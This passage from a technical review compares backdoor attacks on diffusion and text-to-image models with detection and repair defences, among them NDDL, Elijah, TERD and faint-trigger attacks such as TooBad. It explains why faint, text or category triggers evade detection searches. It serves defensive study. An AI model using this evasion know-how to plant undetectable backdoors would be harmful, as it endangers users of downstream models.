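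They also compared TNC-Detox with two editing methods, REFACT and UCE, which change what the model associates with a trigger the defender has already located. The average ASR was 0.485 after REFACT and 0.232 after UCE, but UCE doubled the FID for ordinary prompts. REFACT nearly eliminated the one-token trigger but left the sentence trigger with an ASR of 0.745. It did much better in Wang and colleagues' *T2IShield* paper, where it cut the ASR from 0.97 to 0.01. The triggers there were single characters and short words, which helps explain the difference.

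TNC-Detox also worked on SDXL, leaving ASRs between 0 and 0.055 with Stable Diffusion v1.4 still as the reference. The reference model therefore doesn't need the same architecture as the suspect model.

To test whether the repair would hold, Wang and colleagues repeated the one-token trigger up to five times in the same prompt. Even with five copies, only about 0.1% of the images showed the target. This is a good test of the known trigger but provides little evidence about other triggers. All the training prompts are variants of one flagged prompt, so a second backdoor with a different trigger could survive.

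### Learning what normal denoising looks like

TNC-Detect relies on one statistic, so it misses any attack that doesn't disturb that statistic. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict how a benign generation continues from one step to the next. Their method, NDDL, flags prompts for which the predictions are wrong.

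At each step, NDDL summarizes the state of the generation as a list of numbers, r_t, computed from the cross-attention maps, the noisy image and the predicted noise. The numbers from the attention maps include how widely attention is spread over the words and how much it differs between attention heads (parallel parts of a layer). Those from the noisy image and the predicted noise include the overall size of their values, the balance of coarse and fine detail, and the change since the previous step. NDDL rescales each number using its median and typical spread over benign generations.

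The small network receives r_t and the timestep, and predicts the change to the next state. The error for one step is

E_t = (1/d) · ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

where r̂_{t+1} is the predicted state and d is the number of values in it. (In this notation, t counts forward through the denoising steps.) NDDL averages the error over short windows, five steps long in the tests of different denoising stages, and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. Short windows matter because a brief disturbance would disappear in an average over all 50 steps. The threshold is a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean score of benign validation prompts.

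Li and colleagues support the method with a bound. If the predictor's error on normal transitions is at most η, and the backdoor changes a transition by δ, then the error on the triggered transition is at least δ − η. The detector can therefore separate triggered transitions from normal ones whenever δ is more than twice η.

The bound assumes that the predictor would also be accurate for a normal step taken from a triggered state, although it was never trained on such states. Poor predictions from these states would often help detection. Poor predictions could also cause false alarms for benign prompts unlike those in the training set.

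The table gives NDDL's detection accuracy for each attack, with NaviT2I for comparison. MasqLoRA hides the backdoor in a small add-on module, Rickrolling puts it in the text encoder, and STEBA is a recent attack designed to require few resources to train.

| Attack | NaviT2I, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | NDDL, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | NDDL, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 96.3% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| EvilEdit | 94.8% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
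| MasqLoRA | 91.3% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Rickrolling | 88.0% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| STEBA | 79.8% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

NDDL was less accurate on transformer-based models, scoring 91.2% on Stable Diffusion v3.5 and 92.3% on PixArt-α. NaviT2I failed on Stable Diffusion 3 in the TNC-Defense tests, but it scored 83.8% against the Rickrolling attack on v3.5, so it does not fail on every transformer-based model.

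NDDL can also locate the trigger by replacing each word in turn with several neutral ones, such as "the" or "of", and checking how far the score falls. It identified every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of those with a sentence trigger. This is much slower than detection, because trying nine neutral words in each position of a ten-word prompt takes 90 extra runs.

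### Why the published results disagree

One NDDL result conflicts with the case for TNC. When Li and colleagues used only the numbers from the predicted noise, accuracy against BadT2I fell to 58.7%. TNC-Detect also uses only the predicted noise, yet it scored over 90% against the same attack on the same version of Stable Diffusion.

For a model with four noise channels, such as Stable Diffusion v1.5, NDDL describes the noise with 24 numbers, only four of which measure the change since the previous step. Averaging over all 24 would dilute a spike in those four. TNC-Detect uses only the change and compares each timestep with its own boundary. The two methods were also tested on different prompts. The 58.7% therefore shows that NDDL's summary of the noise is weak by itself, not that the noise contains too little information.

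NDDL scored 63.5% with attention alone, 89.8% with attention and the noisy image, and 99.0% with all three sources. The middle third of generation was the most useful and the beginning the least. This agrees with TNC-Detect's results for the personalised backdoor but not with NaviT2I's reliance on the first step.

NDDL appeared about seven months after TNC-Defense, but Li and colleagues do not compare the two. The two methods' scores come from different tests, and the older detectors' scores differ considerably between tests. The table gives detection accuracy against EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5, using the classifier version of T2IShield where a paper reports it separately.

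| Detector | Zhai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 50.8% | 49.1% | 85.3% |
| UFID | 47.2% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| NaviT2I | 71.7% | 63.4% | 94.8% |
| TNC-Detect | – | 74.4% | – |
| NDDL | – | – | 98.5% |

All three older detectors did better in Li and colleagues' tests, T2IShield by about 35 percentage points. The other two papers used captions of photographs, while Li and colleagues used prompts written by users of an image generator. Their attacks may also have been stronger. Much of the gap between NDDL's 98.5% and TNC-Detect's 74.4% therefore probably comes from differences between the tests.

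The results for NaviT2I on personalised backdoors differ even more. Zhai and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy, and Wang and colleagues measured 52.7%. Zhai's group used a trigger that turned a car into a dog, and they kept only prompts for which the backdoor had worked. Wang's group used a trigger that turned a dog into a dog toy, a smaller change that appeared later in generation. A detector's average over several attacks therefore depends heavily on which version of each attack the researchers chose.

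### Benign prompts in place of clean images

None of these detectors recovers a trigger by optimisation, and none needs real clean images, but each needs something else.

| Method | Access to the model | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| DisDet | Starting noise | Random noise |
| UFID | Finished images, several per request | A small validation set and an image encoder |
| T2IShield | Attention maps | Benign prompts and prompts with known triggers |
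| NaviT2I | Weights and layer outputs | Benign prompts |
| TNC-Detect | Noise logs | 500 benign prompts |
| TNC-Detox | Weights | A flagged prompt, a language model and a reference image generator |
| NDDL | Weights and internal states | Benign prompts for training and for the threshold |

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) describes a detector based on rescaling cross-attention. Like NaviT2I and NDDL, it assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a small set of benign inputs.

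A company can write benign prompts or take them from a public collection, then get the noise predictions by running the suspect model on them. Li and colleagues describe their set of benign prompts as limited but don't say how many they used for training. NDDL probably needs more prompts than a method that only estimates a mean and a standard deviation, because it has to learn a pattern of transitions.

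TNC-Detect can still work when a few of its baseline prompts contain the trigger. Suppose a share p of them do, and all produce the same large spike. The spikes raise the baseline's mean and standard deviation, so a triggered prompt can never be more than √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, however large its spike. If p is 1%, the limit is about 10, well above the largest coefficient of 6, so a strong spike would still cross the boundary. If p is 14%, the limit is below 2.5, and the detector would miss the backdoor at every timestep. Accidental contamination on that scale is unlikely unless the trigger is a common word or phrase.

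The larger drawback of giving up trigger inversion is that the defender has to wait for an attack. A model can serve thousands of benign requests without any of these detectors showing whether it has a backdoor, and TNC-Detox can't begin a repair until someone uses the trigger.

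## Triggers that leave little measurable shift

An attacker who knows about these defences could try to build a backdoor without the trigger shift that the defences detect. Defenders have usually replied that such an attack would fail because the backdoor needs the shift to work, and their own tests seemed to confirm this. Later attacks kept the shift but used triggers so faint that the defences' searches missed them.

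### The argument that evasion defeats itself

An and colleagues tried to hide the shift from Elijah by suppressing it at timestep T or introducing it only at T − 1, and both attempts failed. They give no success rates, so it is unclear whether the backdoors never worked or worked only some of the time.

*A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* calls the attacker's problem a "logical deadlock", citing the test in which adding DIFFDEFEND's removal loss to the attack cut the ASR below 5%. But the attacker can keep the shift and avoid this problem if the trigger is so hard to find that the defender's search returns a different pattern. None of these tests covers that case, because they all changed the training and kept the trigger the same.

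An and colleagues' timing result also looks less general now. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) confined the shift to the middle half of denoising, so the network learned only ordinary denoising for the earliest steps. The backdoor placed a small magenta square in pictures of one chosen class, such as one kind of traffic sign. With the DDIM sampler, triggered noise produced the square in 30% to 98% of that class's images, depending on the dataset and type of attack, compared with 4% to 22% for ordinary noise.

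With the DDPM sampler, adding the trigger often made little difference, which is roughly what the sampler's arithmetic predicts. A clean network treats the trigger as noise, and DDPM gradually removes it, leaving about 11% by timestep 750. DDIM adds the predicted noise back at every step, so nearly all of the trigger remains until the backdoored steps begin.

### Two attacks with faint triggers

In *UIBDiffusion* (2025), Han, Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual stop sign or grey box with a trigger that looks like weak, unstructured noise. They tested Elijah on models backdoored at seven poison rates from 5% to 90%. Elijah detected none of the backdoors, and the attack success rate was still 100% after its repair. When they added the triggers Elijah recovered to fresh noise, those for the grey box and stop sign activated their backdoors, but the one for the faint trigger did not.

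The failed repairs also damaged some of the models. The change in FID ranged from −0.98 to +14.85. These must be FID points, because a 98% drop would mean almost perfect images. One of Han and colleagues' models had an FID of 19.77 before any repair, so a rise of nearly 15 points is a large loss of quality.

TERD did no better. Han and colleagues tested its input-level detector on only one combination of trigger and target, and it classified all the noise, benign and triggered, as benign. For comparison, they quote TERD's developers, who reported that the detector caught all the triggered noise for six combinations with visible triggers.

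Truong and Le ran three defences against UIBDiffusion and TooBad, their own attack with a faint trigger. They also tested versions of TooBad with one of its two limits removed. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each defence detected.

| Trigger | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible stop sign (VillanDiffusion) | 15% | 86% | 100% |
| TooBad, values may change by any amount | 10% | 77% | 100% |
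| TooBad, any number of values may change | 3% | 12% | 14% |
| TooBad, both limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UIBDiffusion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Elijah's scores of zero are weak evidence here because it also missed most of the visible triggers. The results for TERD and PureDiffusion are more informative. Both worked well on the stop-sign trigger, but their detection rates fell sharply when the attack limited how much each value could change.

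Together, TooBad's limits keep the norm of the trigger (the square root of the sum of its squared values) below about 3.7, compared with about 24 for a 14 × 14 white square. Yet the backdoor was strong, with an ASR of 98% at a 5% poison rate. This contradicts the premise that a backdoor strong enough to work must leave a shift large enough for a search to find. Han and colleagues say that their trigger causes a shift similar to that of a visible one, and they attribute its success to the lack of a clear pattern for the search to reconstruct.

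The recovered triggers were far from the real ones, at a distance of 40 to 41 for both attacks and all three defences. A TooBad trigger has a norm of at most 3.7, so the recovered patterns had norms of at least 36. An all-zero pattern would have been about ten times closer. Elijah's random starting pattern has a norm of about 32, so its search probably finished further from the trigger than it began.

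These distances make TERD's score of zero hard to explain. TERD flags a model when the recovered pattern is large, and a pattern with a norm of 36 has a mean divergence of about 0.21, more than twice that of the white square. If searches on clean models end close to the blank pattern, as the TERD paper reports, both TERD and PureDiffusion's divergence test should have flagged all the TooBad models. Perhaps the searches on clean models also ended at large patterns in these tests, which would have raised the thresholds. In that case, the defences failed partly because of how they were calibrated, not only because the trigger is faint.

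### How visible a faint trigger is

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger with a norm of 4 to the starting noise of a 32 × 32 colour image. The noise has 3,072 values, each with a variance of 1. If the trigger is spread evenly, it changes each value by only about 0.07.

A defender who knows the trigger's direction can measure how far an input lies along it by taking the dot product of the input and the trigger and dividing by 4, the trigger's norm. This projection has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for clean noise, and a mean of 4 for triggered noise.

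A defender who doesn't know the trigger's direction can use the squared norm of the whole input instead. The trigger raises the average squared norm by 4², or 16, but the squared norm of clean noise already has a standard deviation of about 78.

| | Direction known | Direction unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Projection onto the trigger | Squared norm of the input |
| Clean average | 0 | 3,072 |
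| Clean standard deviation | 1 | 78.4 |
| Increase caused by the trigger | 4 | 16 |
| Increase in standard deviations | 4 | 0.2 |
| Triggered inputs caught at a 5% false positive rate | 99% | 7.5% |

If the direction of the shift is unknown, the check is barely better than flagging 5% of inputs at random. A histogram of the input values, as in DisDet, has the same problem, because an evenly spread trigger raises their variance by only half a percent.

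If several inputs contain the same trigger, averaging them preserves the trigger and partly cancels the noise. For n inputs with average x̄, the quantity n · ‖x̄‖² has the same mean and standard deviation on clean inputs as the squared norm of a single input, but a shared trigger adds 16n instead of 16. This shift is about 0.2n standard deviations, or 1 for five inputs and 4 for twenty. Summing the squared norms of the individual inputs would require about 380 inputs to reach 4 standard deviations.

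The calculation assumes that every input in the pool contains the trigger. If only a share p of them do, the average contains p times the trigger, and the signal is multiplied by p². If 100 of 10,000 requests contain the trigger, the signal is back to 0.2 standard deviations. Reaching 4 at the same share would take about 200,000 requests. Pooling is therefore useful for a batch that already looks suspicious, such as repeated requests from one account, but much less useful for a service's whole traffic.

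**Searching a model.** A defender who inspects a downloaded model has no triggered inputs to pool. Random noise is easy to generate, but none of it contains the trigger, so the defender has to propose a pattern and see how the model responds.

If the true trigger were known, Elijah's loss could be used to check it, even for a trigger this faint. With a batch of 100, the loss at the true trigger would be about 5.5 if the network returns half of the trigger, as BadDiffusion's training intends, and about 5.9 if it responds as a clean network would. This difference is measurable because the loss varies by only about 0.07 from batch to batch.

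Reaching the right pattern is much harder. A random pattern with a norm of 4 typically has a component of only about 0.07 along the trigger. Ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, and the network has to keep producing ordinary pictures despite this variation. It should therefore respond to the random pattern almost exactly as a clean network would, which gives the search almost no gradient to follow. The blank pattern is only 4 away from the trigger and has an equally low loss, so even a search that came close to the trigger could easily miss it.

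Triggers are easier to hide in larger images. Han and colleagues give a norm of 12.74 for their trigger on 256 × 256 faces. Taken at face value, a trigger of that size shifts the input by almost 13 standard deviations along the trigger's direction, but raises the input's squared norm by only about 0.26 of the squared norm's standard deviation.

### A faint trigger can leak

On small images, a faint trigger has a cost for the attacker. Some ordinary noise happens to lie as far along the trigger's direction as triggered noise does, and no network can tell the two apart perfectly. A standard result on testing between two bell curves gives a lower limit on how often ordinary noise must produce the target:

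leak rate ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(ASR) − ‖r‖ )

Here ‖r‖ is the norm of the trigger, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With an ASR of 98% and a norm of 3.7, the leak rate is at least 5%. A hundred images generated without the trigger should include about five copies of the target, so a defender could find the target without running a search.

If a large untriggered batch contains no targets, the trigger must be stronger than its stated limits allow. UIBDiffusion's figures already suggest this. Han and colleagues report a trigger norm of 1.80 on CIFAR-10 and an ASR of 100%. With a trigger of that size, even a 99% ASR would force about 70% of untriggered images to be the target, which anyone would notice. However, they measured the norm on poisoned images, so the pattern they add to the noise is probably on a larger scale. If the images were scaled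 from 0 to 1, the norm in the noise would be 3.6, and at least 10% of untriggered images would still be the target.

This check stops working at much larger norms. At a norm of 6, the minimum leak rate for an ASR of 98% is about 0.004%. That norm is still only a quarter of the white square's, and it raises the squared norm of a 32 × 32 input by less than half a standard deviation.

### How strong the evidence is

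Two separate groups found that faint triggers defeat Elijah and TERD, so a simple mistake by one of them is a less likely explanation. But both groups were promoting an attack, which looked better when a defence failed. Truong and Le also developed PureDiffusion, so they presumably ran it competently. Still, as noted earlier, the 0% accuracy in their table makes little sense if the test included clean models.

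The two groups also disagree about how well UIBDiffusion works. Han and colleagues report an ASR of 100% at a 5% poison rate, but Truong and Le measured 16% at that rate and 74% at 10%. Some of the models that the defences missed may therefore have had weak backdoors, which are harder to detect whatever the trigger looks like.

Most of these defence tests used 32 × 32 images and similar networks. *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a different setting. It puts the backdoor in the image representations learned by transformer-based models that also generate images. Elijah detected 5% of these backdoors at a 5% poison rate and 18% at a 50% rate, compared with 82% to 100% of BadDiffusion backdoors on the same kind of model. TERD detected about 7%, compared with 85% for BadDiffusion.

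BadRSSD shows that these defences can fail on larger models, but it is weaker evidence about faint triggers. Its networks predict a clean image representation instead of noise, so Elijah's usual loss must be changed to fit them. Wang and colleagues also describe Elijah as pruning neurons, but the original method retrains the whole network, so their version may differ from the one An and colleagues published.

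Aiken and colleagues argue that even faint noise triggers have little practical value because attackers normally can't control the starting noise. They designed their own attack to produce its target at a certain rate from ordinary noise. Their objection to noise triggers is weaker for inpainting, where the attacker may control part of the input.

### What a fair test would add

The most useful experiment would start each search at the attacker's true trigger. If the search stays there and the detector flags the model, the loss works for that trigger, but the search has trouble reaching it. More restarts, or smaller starting patterns than Elijah's, might help. If the search moves away, the loss itself is the problem, and more computing time won't fix it.

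The test should also vary the trigger's norm in small steps, from a visible square down to TooBad's limit, while keeping the ASR the same. Truong and Le's comparison has only a few points and changes the kind of pattern along with the norm. Smaller steps with the same kind of pattern would show whether detection fades gradually or fails suddenly, and at what norm.

Researchers should test each group of backdoored models alongside matching clean models trained with the same software, and report both detection and false positive rates. They should also count how often the target appears without a trigger. Neither comparison includes Diff-Cleanse, which might do better on faint triggers because it doesn't rely on the shift, although its search also has to find the right pattern. The DIFFDEFEND paper reports tests only on BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, so the method's resistance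 to faint triggers is unknown.

A group with no attack or defence of its own should run the comparison, on larger images and transformer-based models as well as the usual small ones. The benchmark code that Lin and colleagues have released would give it a common starting point. The developers of each defence should be allowed to choose its settings before they see the results, because settings tuned for stop signs and white squares may work poorly against a trigger with a norm of 4.

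## Backdoors with text triggers or varied targets

A faint trigger is hard to find, but it is still part of the noise and always produces the same image. Other backdoors hide the trigger in the prompt, produce a different image every time, or need no trigger in the diffusion model's input.

### Category targets in TrojDiff

TrojDiff can make a model produce a single image, such as a picture of Mickey Mouse, or any image from a chosen category. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues trained models to turn triggered noise into any horse, a class already in the training data, or into any handwritten 8, which was new to the model. The triggered noise has the same form in each case. The attacker changes only the target images, using either one picture throughout training or many pictures from the category. The horse target requires no added images because training reuses the horses in the dataset.

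| Target on CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | Hello Kitty blended into the noise | White square in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Any horse | ASR 90.1% | ASR 79.3% |
| Any handwritten 8 | ASR 99.3% | ASR 99.8% |
| One picture of Mickey Mouse | Mean squared error 0.00001 | Mean squared error 0.000015 |

A classifier judged whether each image showed a horse. It recognised only 90.0% of real test photographs of horses, so it recognised horses in images generated with the blended trigger as often as in real photographs.

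Backdoors with varied targets need some randomness at every pixel of the starting noise. When Chen and colleagues made the white square completely solid, a grey patch remained in the corner of the generated images, and the share of images that resembled real handwritten 8s fell from 75% to 40%. They therefore kept 10% of the noise inside the square. The noise there has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, a difference that a defender could look for in the starting noise.

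### Detection scores when the target varies

A rough calculation shows why category targets are a problem for the uniformity score, the average distance between images generated with the same candidate trigger. The squared distance between two independent images is, on average, twice their total pixel variance. That variance is close to 0 for a fixed target, but for a category target it is the variance within the category.

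If restricting the images to horses removes 10% of the pixel variance, the average distance falls by only about 5%. PureDiffusion flags a model when the distance falls to a fifth of its normal value, which would require the images to lose 96% of their variance. Images of horses differ too much in colour, pose and background for that. Even handwritten 8s can be far apart, because moving a white stroke slightly changes many pixels.

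When the target is a category, such as horses, the total-variation loss should be more reliable than the uniformity score, because pictures of horses are ordinary, smooth images. However, the threshold version of DIFFDEFEND flags a model only if both scores are low. This rule reduces false alarms, but a model with a category target will pass if its uniformity score is normal.

The search for the trigger should be less affected. At timestep T the target is almost invisible, so it makes little difference whether the backdoor targets one image of a horse or many different ones. The same applies to PureDiffusion's consistency loss, which compares two runs only in the early steps. TERD's test for whole models should also still work, since it doesn't use the images.

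A defender could also count how many images in a batch fall into each category. About one in ten images from a clean CIFAR-10 model should be a horse, so ten or more horses in a batch of 16 would happen by chance less than once in a million batches. This test needs a classifier that covers the target's category. The defender would also have to run it on clean models, because an unfamiliar pattern might push them towards one kind of picture too.

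### Targets in the published tests

The published results provide little evidence on category targets. An and colleagues measure an attack's success by comparing the output with one target image. That comparison doesn't work when the target is a category such as "any horse", so their TrojDiff repair results presumably apply to attacks with a single target image.

Mo and colleagues trained TERD's detector on backdoored models that all had the same target. Lin and colleagues independently tested TERD in their BackdoorDM benchmark, using TrojDiff with a single cartoon cat as the target. TERD's input-level detector made no errors, but this result may not hold when the target is a category of images.

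PureDiffusion's tests on difficult triggers also used a fixed target image, either a hat or a cat. Truong and Le scored the recovered triggers partly by how closely the generated images resembled that target.

DIFFDEFEND's results hint that detection is less accurate when a backdoor's target images vary. With thresholds alone, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.5% for BadDiffusion and 96.0% for TrojDiff. *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* attributes the difference to TrojDiff's more varied images. But the paper measures ASR against one target image, so the variation was probably small. A backdoor that targets a whole category of images could reduce accuracy much more.

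Diff-Cleanse is the exception, with the results for whole classes described earlier.

### Why a noise search cannot recover a prompt trigger

A text-to-image model receives the prompt separately from the noisy image. Wei and colleagues give the usual training loss for latent diffusion, which in slightly simplified notation is

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, e(c))‖² ]

where z_t is the noisy compressed image, c is the prompt and e is the text encoder. As with VillanDiffusion's prompt version, a triggered prompt leaves both the starting noise and the training goal ε unchanged, so there is no trigger shift.

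To run Elijah's search on a model with a text trigger, the defender would need a prompt as well as a noise pattern. Almost any prompt they choose will lack the trigger, so the model will behave like a clean one whatever pattern they add. If the prompt happened to contain the trigger, the model would generate the target without any pattern, and there would still be no trigger in the noise for the search to find.

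Elijah's loss can't simply be reused to search for trigger words either. It compares the network's prediction with a multiple of the trigger, which works because both have the shape of an image. A phrase doesn't have that shape, so the prediction can't be compared with a multiple of it.

The DIFFDEFEND paper states in its conclusion that the method assumes a trigger in the noise and a linear shift, and that it has limited ability to handle text triggers and nonlinear shifts. PureDiffusion has a similar restriction because Truong and Le assume that a backdoored model must preserve the trigger shift at every timestep.

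Searching through possible prompts would be practical only for very short triggers. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.5 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testing each token with four images would require about 200,000 images. There are about 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens, so searching for even a two-token trigger would be impractical without some way to narrow the search.

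### Poisoned text encoders and edited attention layers

The Rickrolling attack changes only the text encoder. In the version that Lin and colleagues tested, the trigger is an accented "o" in place of a normal one, and the encoder gives any prompt containing it an encoding close to that of "A photo of a cat". The noise predictor is unchanged, so a search that examines only that network can't find the backdoor, whatever loss it uses.

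If the poisoned encoder perfectly imitated the encoding of a normal prompt for a cat, the denoising process would look exactly as it does for that prompt. NDDL still detected Rickrolling reliably. The encoder's imitation may be imperfect, or generating a simple cat photograph may look different from generating images for the longer prompts in NDDL's baseline.

A simpler check is to compare the encoder's weights with the published original. If they differ and the developer has no good reason for the change, the defender can put the original encoder back. This works without images or knowledge of the trigger, but it doesn't help if the developer trained a custom encoder.

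EvilEdit changes the cross-attention layers. Each layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, with K = W_K · e(c) and V = W_V · e(c)

where Q comes from the noisy image, d is a scaling constant, and W_K and W_V are weight matrices that process the encoded prompt. EvilEdit alters weights in these layers so that the encoding of "beautiful dog" has roughly the effect that the target's encoding had before. In the benchmark, this took 17 seconds and no training images. Prompts without the phrase should produce nearly the same values as before, so a noise search would again be examining an almost clean model.

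Lin and colleagues also found that the two main kinds of backdoor affect neurons differently over the course of generation. In a BadDiffusion model, some neurons responded much more strongly to triggered noise at the start, and the difference then faded. In a text-to-image model backdoored through DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject, clearer differences appeared later. These are visualisations of individual models, but they are another reason not to rely on the first denoising step for prompt triggers.

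### Defence results by type of target

BackdoorDM covers five types of target but reports defence results only for fixed images and replaced objects. The appendix introduces results for patches and styles but doesn't include them.

When the target was a fixed image, Lin and colleagues measured the error between the triggered output and the target. A successful defence should increase this error without raising the FID of ordinary images. The table adds the changes they report to the values before the defence.

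| Attack | Defence | Error from target, before and after | FID, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 0.02 → 0.36 | 18.21 → 18.57 |
| VillanDiffusion, noise trigger | Elijah | 0.03 → 0.16 | 13.50 → 15.03 |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 0.07 → 0.11 | 19.71 → 31.36 |
| InviBackdoor, faint noise trigger | Elijah | 0.095 → 0.095 | 58.19 → 18.93 |
| VillanDiffusion, prompt trigger | T2IShield | 0.001 → 0.161 | 28.81 → 64.55 |
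| VillanDiffusion, prompt trigger | Textual Perturbation | 0.001 → 0.081 | 28.81 → 138.80 |

Elijah clearly worked on BadDiffusion, but its results on the other noise triggers were much weaker than those its developers reported. If unrelated images have an error of about 0.36 against the target image of a cat, an error of 0.16 on VillanDiffusion could mean that more than half of the triggered images still matched the cat.

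The TrojDiff result is harder to interpret because the attack was weak. Its error before the repair was 0.07, compared with about 0.00001 in Chen and colleagues' own test with a fixed image. The error stayed at 0.07 at every poison rate from 10% to 90%, so the benchmark's version of the attack may not have worked properly.

Both defences against the prompt trigger badly damaged ordinary images. Textual Perturbation rewrites each prompt before generation, here by substituting synonyms. This can disrupt a trigger phrase but also change what the user asked for.

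The object-replacement attacks turned a dog into a cat. GPT-4o judged whether the cat appeared and how much of the rest of the prompt the image preserved.

| Attack | Part the attacker changes | Rest of the prompt preserved | ASR before defence | ASR after Textual Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 5.5% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| BadT2I | Noise predictor | 82.2% | 40.3% | 83.3% |
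| Textual inversion | Encoding of a new word | 30.3% | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention layers | 85.3% | 61.1% | 45.0% |

The preservation figures matter for detectors that rely on similarity between images. A Rickrolling prompt produces little more than a cat whatever else it contains, while an EvilEdit prompt still produces the requested beach or sofa. T2IShield instead uses similarity between the attention maps for different words. Lin and colleagues found that these maps became alike in the VillanDiffusion model with a prompt trigger but remained distinct in the EvilEdit model.

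Surprisingly, Textual Perturbation made BadT2I more effective. BadT2I's trigger is an invisible character, so replacing words with synonyms may leave it intact. The replacement might also sometimes turn "dog" into "cat", since the two words have similar encodings. Running the same rewritten prompts through a clean model would test the second explanation.

T2IShield reduced the ASR to 0 for all four attacks and for a fifth based on DreamBooth, but accuracy on ordinary prompts also fell to 0 in every case. Either the repair destroyed the models or the benchmark recorded failed runs as zeros, so these results are not evidence of a useful repair.

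TNC-Defense, described earlier, removed patch backdoors in its developers' tests. The benchmark includes no independent check of that result and no test of removing style backdoors.

### A backdoor in correct-looking images

The attack in *Data-Chain Backdoor* (December 2025), mentioned earlier as a problem for self-repair, works even when the diffusion model generates the right subject. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the training images of one class, such as golf balls. The model then generates pictures of golf balls that carry the pattern, while its pictures of other classes stay clean.

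**Example – A developer needs more training images**

A developer downloads the model and uses only class names as prompts to generate extra images for training a classifier. Every image has the right label, but all the golf ball images contain the pattern, so the classifier learns to associate the pattern with golf balls. An attacker can later add the pattern to a picture of something else and make the classifier label it as a golf ball.

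The researchers tested the whole chain, training each classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images. ASR here is the share of patterned test images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class.

| Diffusion model | Pattern | ASR on the classifier | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | SIG, regular stripes | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | U-COMBAT, a learned pattern | 79.8% | 94.2% |
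| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SIG | 63.7% | 84.8% |
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 | U-COMBAT | 46.5% | 85.2% |

The developer would find the classifier's accuracy reassuring. On CIFAR-10, training with the compromised images raised it slightly above the 93.8% reached without generated images. When only half of the chosen class's training images carried the stripes, the diffusion model reproduced the stripes less consistently, so the ASR fell from 99.6% to 76.3%.

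Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion is harder because its image compression blurs fine detail and denoising tends to smooth away the rest. The researchers therefore trained the U-COMBAT pattern to survive blurring and used the same pattern for every image. They also penalised the diffusion model for treating clean and patterned images alike, and trained it to keep other classes normal. Without that last step, the pattern spread to other classes, the ASR fell to 0.2% and FID rose from 24.84 to 73.53.

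### Which tests could notice it

The researchers tested defences on the classifiers but not on the diffusion model, so most of the table below is inferred from how the tests work.

| Test | Likely or actual result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion in the noise | Finds nothing, because the noise carries no trigger | Reasoning |
| Similarity of generated images | Looks normal, because the golf balls vary as usual | Reasoning |
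| TNC-Detect and NDDL | Probably miss it, because "golf ball" is an ordinary prompt and the pattern is part of the model's normal behaviour | Reasoning |
| FID | 24.84 to 25.23, compared with 23.07 for a clean fine-tuned model | Measurement |
| Neural Cleanse on the classifier | Did not flag the backdoor | Measurement |
| Fine-Pruning, which removes little-used neurons from the classifier | Found no setting with both high accuracy and a low ASR | Measurement |

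The small rise in FID would be visible only to a defender who had a clean model fine-tuned in the same way.

Averaging many images of one class is more promising. Suppose each pixel varies by about 60 between golf-ball pictures, on a scale from 0 to 255. Averaging 400 pictures reduces this variation to about 3. A pattern that changes a pixel by 10 in every picture would remain after averaging and could become visible. The attackers use one pattern for the whole class, which helps the diffusion model learn it but also makes this test easier.

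The average of many golf ball images has its own structure, such as a pale circle in the middle, which could make a blurred pattern hard to distinguish. The defender should therefore compare the average with one from a clean reference model given the same prompts. Regular stripes would be easier to spot, because they produce a sharp peak in the average image's spatial frequency spectrum. A pattern that changed from image to image could escape both checks.
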